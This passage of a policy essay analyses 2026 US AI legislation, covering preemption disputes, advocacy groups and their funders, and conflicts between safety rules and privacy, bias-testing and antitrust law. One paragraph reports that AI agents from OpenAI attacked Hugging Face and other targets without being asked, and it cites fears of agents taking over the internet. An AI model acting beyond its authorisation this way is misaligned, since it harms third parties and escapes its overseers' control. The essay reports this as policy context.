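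Part of this argument is the complaint about a patchwork of state rules. But a federal floor could still be effective at preventing catastrophe. It would bind careless developers in states with no AI law, and stricter states could make up for weaknesses in the federal rules.

Thierer has a stronger case on his other point, a prediction about votes. Republicans have fought for preemption since 2025 and have little reason to give up their main demand. Maloy's support for a floor shows that not all Republicans insist on it, but the SAFE AI Act will need many more Republicans like her, especially in the Senate.

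Thierer's request was also fairly narrow. He mentioned state regulation of frontier models, which is close to what the FRONTIER Act would cancel, but did not mention state rules on hiring or privacy. If other Republicans would settle for that, Democrats would not have to give up protections against present harms to get a safety law. Scalise's vagueness is more worrying for Democrats, because almost any local policy could count as "bad".

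### The advocacy groups

The groups that oppose preemption want to protect different state laws. Unions such as those in the AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, want limits on automated management. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other civil rights groups defend rules on discrimination and surveillance, and child safety campaigners want rules on chatbots. Safety organizations such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety's political arm mostly care about laws like SB 53.

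A broad preemption clause unites advocacy groups against it. The AFL-CIO, the ACLU and ARI all opposed the preemption in the June draft, though they could easily have disagreed about which AI harm is worst.

A narrow preemption clause strains the alliance more than a broad one. It mainly cancels state laws on catastrophic risk and offers safety groups a stronger federal law in return, so the alliance's other members lose their most urgent reason to object. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft because its preemption was too broad. The group endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed the clause, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, published by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor. Her office naturally presents the endorsement as a triumph, but the change in the bill does match the group's original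 complaint.

Several safety organizations also welcomed the July bill. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, collects their reactions. Bullock of LawAI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode said the bill was meaningfully better than the draft, though important issues remained. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, called it the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

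ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* gives the same problem more weight. The preemption would take effect immediately, while the market in licensed verifiers would take years to set up. If Congress passed the bill early in 2027 and the verifiers began work in January 2029, Illinois's audits, due to start in January 2028, would never happen. For a year, no law would require audits of the most powerful models. The sponsors could easily fix this by delaying the preemption until the federal audits begin.

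ARI also feared that courts would apply the clause to laws that protect patients and consumers from unsafe AI. The bill's supporters would then have unintentionally given up protections against present harms.

In September, twenty organizations signed a letter to the Senate, which ARI (2026) published. The signers included safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI, consumer groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, the child safety group Common Sense Media, and the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life. They asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

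| Group | Main interest | June draft | FRONTIER Act in July | Signed the September letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | AI policy, including frontier risk | Opposed | Wanted critical changes | Yes |
| Encode | AI safety | Campaigned against preemption | Welcomed it, with reservations | Yes |
| Public Knowledge | Consumers | Opposed | Endorsed it | Yes |
| AVERI | Auditing AI | Its policy director had concerns | Welcomed it, with reservations | No |

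Encode and Public Knowledge praised a bill with a federal ceiling on catastrophic-risk rules, then signed a letter asking for a floor. These positions may be consistent, since a group can prefer a floor and still think a strong bill with narrow preemption is better than no bill, as the Democrat in the scoring example would. By September, a summer of AI incidents had also given them reason to hope for better terms.

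The letter doesn't mention discrimination or privacy. It calls whistleblower protections and further rules on children's chatbots important but leaves them out of its minimum demands. Neither the AFL-CIO nor the ACLU signed. The floor would still help the groups that didn't sign, because states could add their own rules, but the signers used the letter to ask for action on catastrophic risk.

Some progressive groups have taken up AI safety as a cause. In October, Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulations, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). Such a threat from the left would have been unusual in 2023, when many researchers on the left thought warnings about catastrophe helped the industry.

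Others on the left still object. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why Democrats should panic when they could use existing laws. They also suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic's enormous spending might explain a slowdown in AI development better than concern for safety does. Existing law is underused, but it is a poor substitute for a safety law because it doesn't require developers to test whether a model can help with bioweapons before releasing it.

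### Who pays for the safety groups

A few very rich people fund much of the safety movement. Its largest charitable funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has supported the Center for AI Safety, among other groups. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The movement also gets corporate money through Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action.

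Critics object that this money buys attention for the risk the donors care most about. Transformer names Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji, two researchers on algorithmic harm, among those who accuse the safety community of focusing on speculative dangers for ideological reasons. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so critics can reasonably ask whether the movement's donors could profit from the rules it supports.

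AI companies have also asked who funds their critics. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and several other critics to find out whether Musk was backing them. Encode denied that he was.

The safety side's usual reply is that industry has far more money. In 2024 Transformer counted about thirty Meta lobbyists working on AI. It also cited Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, which found that industry and trade associations accounted for two-thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023. This is a good answer to the claim that safety groups control AI policy, but it doesn't address the complaint that a few donors decide which harms advocates work on. The contrast between industry and the safety side is also less clear than it was in 2024, because an AI company now pays for some of the campaigning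 for safety rules.

The groups' conduct is a better defense than their budgets. Calvin was furious about Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which the groups should have welcomed if they were working for the company. Some of the best-known groups also refused the preemption in June, which they should have accepted if their donors wanted safety laws regardless of what was given up for them. These facts don't rule out donor influence. A funder can leave its grantees free to criticize a company and still ensure, by choosing whom to fund, that more people work on bioweapons than on hiring software.

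### Have safety advocates traded away other protections?

Some advocates have at least been willing to accept the bargain. Daniel Parshall, who founded the Canary Institute for AI Policy, recalls in *Congress moves at tech pace* that he described the June draft as "the best AI bill that Congress hasn't introduced yet". He was presumably prepared to accept its broad preemption, though praising a draft falls short of promising to support it unchanged.

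An advocate who thinks AI could kill millions of people might give federal safety duties 20 points in the scoring example. She would accept broad preemption, which subtracts 8 points, and still feel she had done very well. She could make this trade sincerely and still care about people whom biased software rejects.

Most of the prominent safety groups refused the bargain when it was offered. ARI, the Alliance for Secure AI and LawAI all declined to back the June draft as it stood, despite its safety duties. Their refusal helped to protect rules on present harms. They may have cared about the other state laws, wanted to keep their allies, or expected a better offer.

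Many of the same people were much more willing to give up state laws on catastrophic risk. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act accepted the loss of large parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law in exchange for stronger federal powers. They were mostly giving up laws their own side had won. The main exception would arise if a court read the clause broadly enough to cover other safety laws, so ARI's complaint about the drafting deserves more attention than it has had.

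Trahan and Obernolte, who sponsored the June draft, offered to override more state laws than the safety groups did. They included laws on training data and model development, then removed them after unions, consumer groups and safety groups complained. A similar bargain could become tempting in 2027 if Trump offered to sign a strong safety law on condition that it also cancelled state rules on hiring and privacy. Democrats could refuse and wait for a new president in 2029, but waiting would be much harder for an advocate who expects a catastrophe before then.

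## When is safety a good reason to oppose another rule?

Some privacy and competition rules make it harder to prevent catastrophes, which is a sensible reason to oppose or amend them. Lawmakers can resolve most of these conflicts with a short exemption. Cooperation between competing AI developers is the hardest case, because the safety measure some developers now want looks a lot like what competition law exists to stop.

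### Deleting records and detecting misuse

Privacy rules often require companies to collect little personal data and delete it soon, but a developer may need to keep data for a while to detect misuse. Suppose someone planning a cyberattack asks a chatbot 40 harmless-looking questions over two weeks, using three accounts. A filter that checks each question and then discards it would probably miss the plan, but an investigator who could read the conversations together might see it.

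In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring business customers who used its strongest models to let it keep their prompts and the models' answers for at least 30 days before automatically deleting them. Some businesses with sensitive information wanted the company to keep nothing, an arrangement called zero data retention.

The two aims turned out to be fairly compatible. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system, which OpenAI was testing in August, that looks for patterns of misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined warning. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was backing away from its requirement because customers had complained. Anthropic promised a system that would eventually combine zero retention with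 checks for misuse, and customers would store the records themselves or with a cloud provider. Neither company had published many technical details, so it is hard to tell whether these systems catch as much misuse as a central log would.

The pressure on Anthropic came from customers, not a privacy law, and many of the proposed laws would have allowed its 30-day log. Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) finds that state chatbot bills vary, and that some require data minimization and others ban selling conversations or using them for advertising. A developer could obey a sales ban and still check conversations for misuse. A House bill from July 2026 would let chatbot companies keep conversations for up to five years, about 60 times as long as Anthropic's minimum. California's privacy law already lets a business refuse to delete data it reasonably needs for security.

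Wiretapping law is a bigger obstacle. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* warns that a company can meet every disclosure requirement in SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, and still face a class action for recording visitors without valid consent. Companies can usually avoid such lawsuits by asking for consent properly.

Monitoring also protects people from present harms. SB 243 requires companion chatbot companies to have procedures for detecting users who express suicidal thoughts, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). A company can't do that without examining conversations. A sensible exemption would therefore let companies keep records for a fixed period to investigate serious harm of any kind, and forbid them to use those records for advertising or training.

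### Sensitive data and bias tests

Testing whether hiring software treats ethnic groups equally requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity, which privacy laws often treat as especially sensitive. Privacy rules and discrimination rules can therefore conflict, even though both protect people from present harms rather than catastrophe, and a company can use one as a reason to avoid the other.

The amount of data a test needs depends on how the law defines fairness. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of which are incompatible. A tester needs only each applicant's group and result to compare how often the software selects people from each group. Comparing how often it wrongly rejects good applicants also requires evidence of how well the rejected people would have done the job, which could mean collecting much more data about them.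 A legislature can reduce the intrusion by choosing the simpler measure, although that measure will miss some kinds of unfairness.

The EU's AI Act has a narrow privacy exemption for bias testing. Developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data to find and correct bias if other data won't do, but they must delete it afterward. An American state could also ask applicants to give their ethnicity on a separate form that goes only to an outside tester. If 300 of 2,000 applicants belonged to a minority group, the employer might learn that the software had passed 20% of them and 35% of everyone else, without learning which applicants they were. Privacy concerns should therefore shape how a bias test is designed, but they are a poor reason to oppose testing altogether.

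### Publishing details and keeping them from attackers

Transparency rules require developers to publish information, some of which could help an attacker. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest danger. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains that a developer can monitor for misuse when people use a model through the developer's website, but not after they download it. People who download a model can also cheaply retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A law that forced developers to release the weights of every frontier model would be reckless, but California's training-data law requires nothing like that.

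The California law requires only a general summary of the training data. An illustrator might learn from it that a developer had trained a model on pictures from public websites, but a would-be terrorist would learn almost nothing useful. A complete list could be more dangerous. If a developer removed 5,000 virology papers from its training data because they could help someone make a pathogen, a public list of those papers would show that person what to read. The developer could give that list to officials in confidence and publish the rest. California's SB 53 already lets companies cut material from their safety documents to protect public safety.

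Developers also worry that foreign competitors will copy their models through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Just Security cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. But distillation uses the existing model's answers, so hiding a summary of that model's training data would do little to prevent it. Representative Lori Trahan's office didn't claim that hiding the summary would help prevent distillation when it defended cancelling California's law.

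### Competition law and cooperation on safety

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause in AI development could easily fall into that group, because competitors would be agreeing not to make or release products.

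Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, and other developers would stop work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. If each company decided for itself whether to stop, the legal risk would be small, but no company could rely on the others to stop. A formal agreement would be more reliable but carry much more legal risk. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor would be easier to defend in court, although one company's failed test would still delay another's product. The promises and inspections that make a pause work are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

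Courts might not accept safety as a defense in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation and triple damages.

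That warning soon looked justified. In September 2026, Amodei called on companies to slow the improvement of their models and noted that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations, and two days later OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. The complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements. It does not allege that their safety concerns are fake, but an agreement can be illegal even if those concerns are sincere.

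Existing law allows some cooperation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, law firm partner Evan Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But the forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

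Official guidance would help with ordinary information sharing. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained nervous, partly because guidance cannot prevent private lawsuits, so Congress passed an antitrust exemption in 2015.

In July 2026 Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a similar exemption for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information about listed dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control, and agree to delay or limit AI systems to reduce those dangers. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and for no other substantial purpose. The department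 could still ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably make the dangers worse.

The Just Security article, whose authors advised the bill's sponsors, says that these safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". That is somewhat too confident. Companies would have to give notice of a delay but would not need approval, and the notices would stay secret, so customers might never learn that competitors had agreed to withhold a product. The bill's express ban on price-fixing and dividing up markets covers exchanges of information and assistance but not delays, although a delay meant to raise prices would still fail the good-faith requirement. Publishing a short summary of each notice would make the exemption much easier to trust.

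Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One pointed out that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Felstead's preferred solution is a law that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified capability levels. Obeying such a law would not be a conspiracy, so the conflict would largely disappear. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by letting the commerce secretary order a developer to stop work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

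### Should the larger harm come first?

Officials may not have time to work on two rules, even if the rules don't conflict. The argument from priority is that they should then start with the larger expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would do $1 trillion in damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If biased lending software costs 200,000 people $2,000 each a year, the harm is $400 million a year, so under this argument officials should work on preventing the attack first.

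But officials should compare the harm they can prevent, not the total harm. If 50 officials could cut the chance of the attack by a tenth, they would prevent $100 million in expected harm a year. If the same officials could halve the losses from biased lending, they would prevent $200 million a year, so they should start with lending. If they could halve the chance of the attack rather than cut it by a tenth, they would prevent $500 million a year, and the attack would again come first.

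The calculation already counts the lending losses in full, so the certainty of present harms is not a further objection to the argument from priority. But certainty does let officials find out whether a rule worked, by counting unfair refusals before and after it takes effect. They can't do this with an attack that has never happened. Estimates of rare disasters also vary enormously. If the chance of the attack were 1 in 100,000, its expected harm would be only $10 million a year.

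A very low estimate of catastrophic risk has become harder to defend. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could be able to take over the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one executive's guess, but it is a reason to hurry, because a rule adopted after such an attack would be of little use.

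Another reply is that different agencies often handle the two kinds of rule. In Illinois, the emergency management agency receives reports about frontier models, while the Department of Human Rights deals with discrimination in hiring, so closing a discrimination case early would not give the emergency agency more time. This reply is weaker for legislators and attorneys general, who deal with both subjects. It doesn't work for an institute with a single budget, so Britain's decision to end its AI institute's research on bias is one of the better cases for putting the larger harm first.

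Work on one harm can also help with another. Officials who have learned to check auditors and question engineers under a law on children's chatbots should find a frontier law easier to enforce. Swoboda and colleagues similarly argue that investment in AI could pay for work on both current and future harms. The skills overlap only partly, since an expert on employment statistics can't judge a bioweapons test.

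Even when the argument from priority is right, it only supports taking up one bill before another. It doesn't justify repealing a law already in force, because the legislature has already spent the time to pass it and repeal would take more. Repealing California's training-data law would not give people working on bioweapons risk much extra time.

### A test for pretext

The four-part test for companies shows whether an actor has used safety as a reason to oppose another rule, but not whether the reason was good. Four other questions help judge that.

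1. Does the rule actually impede a safety measure that the speaker can name?
2. Would a narrow exemption solve the problem?
3. Does the speaker accept that exemption?
4. Does the speaker support binding safety duties?

A safety objection is weak if the speaker can't name a safety measure that the rule would hinder, although the speaker may be mistaken rather than insincere. If no narrow exemption would work, as with a law forcing developers to publish all weights, the speaker may be right to oppose the whole rule. The best evidence that safety is a pretext is refusing an exemption that would work, because the speaker still opposes the rule once the stated problem is solved. Opposing binding safety duties is weaker evidence by itself, since people can oppose a safety law for honest reasons.

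Hardly anyone has cited catastrophe as a reason to oppose a privacy or discrimination rule, so the best examples come from competition law. Amodei requested a waiver, and CEI (the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank) asked the antitrust agencies to give AI safety work a "safe harbor", meaning protection from antitrust action.

| Question | Amodei | CEI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule impede a named measure? | Yes: coordinated limits on the pace of AI development | Partly: joint safety work, but the request also covers problems that companies can fix alone |
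| Would a narrow exemption solve it? | Mostly | Yes, where a problem exists |
| Does the speaker accept it? | Yes: asked for a narrow waiver | Partly: wants broad coverage, but says the agencies can tailor it |
| Does the speaker support binding safety duties? | Yes | No sign of it: wants to reduce the need for regulation |

Safety is a good enough reason for Amodei's objection. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. His support for binding duties is less convincing because Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model.

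Many people still distrust the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulation would keep out new competitors and the exemption would then let the established companies cooperate. The Trump administration called the companies' bid for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

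If the companies are privately asking for a broad exemption, they fail the test of whether they would accept a narrow one, whatever Amodei has written. Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable and is a reason to write the exemption narrowly, but it doesn't show that the legal problem is imaginary.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but says he supports only regulation that helps Anthropic. Karpf also expects evaluators inside a company to be ineffective unless the government can punish the company. Even if both criticisms are right, the waiver request need not be a pretext, because a company can profit from a measure that its leaders also think necessary. But the criticisms suggest that Congress should order a slowdown itself instead of leaving companies to arrange one.

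CEI's objection fails because its request for a safe harbor is more an argument for fewer rules than an argument about safety. CEI said openly that it wanted the safe harbor partly to "limit the need for heavy-handed regulation". The safe harbor would also have covered hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), which a developer can work on without consulting its competitors.

### Present harms as an argument against safety laws

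People also cite present harms when they oppose laws on catastrophic risk, and the same test applies. Does the safety law impede a named protection against a present harm? Would a narrow change remove the conflict? Does the speaker accept that change and support binding rules on the present harm?

Meta's Nick Clegg did badly on this test when he urged people to worry about problems such as detecting AI-generated content instead of speculative risks. A law on catastrophic risk doesn't stop anyone from labeling an AI-generated picture. Meta began labeling such pictures voluntarily in 2024, but it resisted binding rules. Transformer notes that the company sent European policymakers a 134-page document with suggestions for rewriting the AI Act, which includes a labeling requirement, and in 2025 Meta's lobbyists supported the moratorium on state AI laws.

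In August 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren complained that California's SB 1047 concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrated ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. She had co-written a federal privacy bill, so she clearly supported binding rules on at least one present harm. Her complaint was a good reason to pass more bills, but it was a poor reason to reject SB 1047, because the bill wouldn't have prevented California from regulating discrimination or deepfakes. Governor Newsom signed several deepfake bills that September.

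Newsom used a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047. He objected that the bill did not consider whether companies used an AI system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A year later he vetoed SB 7, which regulated critical decisions about workers, because he considered it too broad. The two vetoes show how easily a politician can reject a safety law for neglecting present harms and then reject a law that addresses them. Newsom signed a narrower version of SB 7 in 2026, so the vetoes don't prove that his concern about present harms was a pretext.

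OpenAI's objection to the Massachusetts bill is stronger. The company says the bill's frequent outside reviews would delay cybersecurity models. Cyberattacks are already harming people, and OpenAI named a specific protection against them that the safety law would impede. A narrow exemption could let trusted defenders use a model while the review continued. Just Security notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models this way, so the arrangement is practical. If OpenAI turned down such an exemption, its objection would look much weaker.
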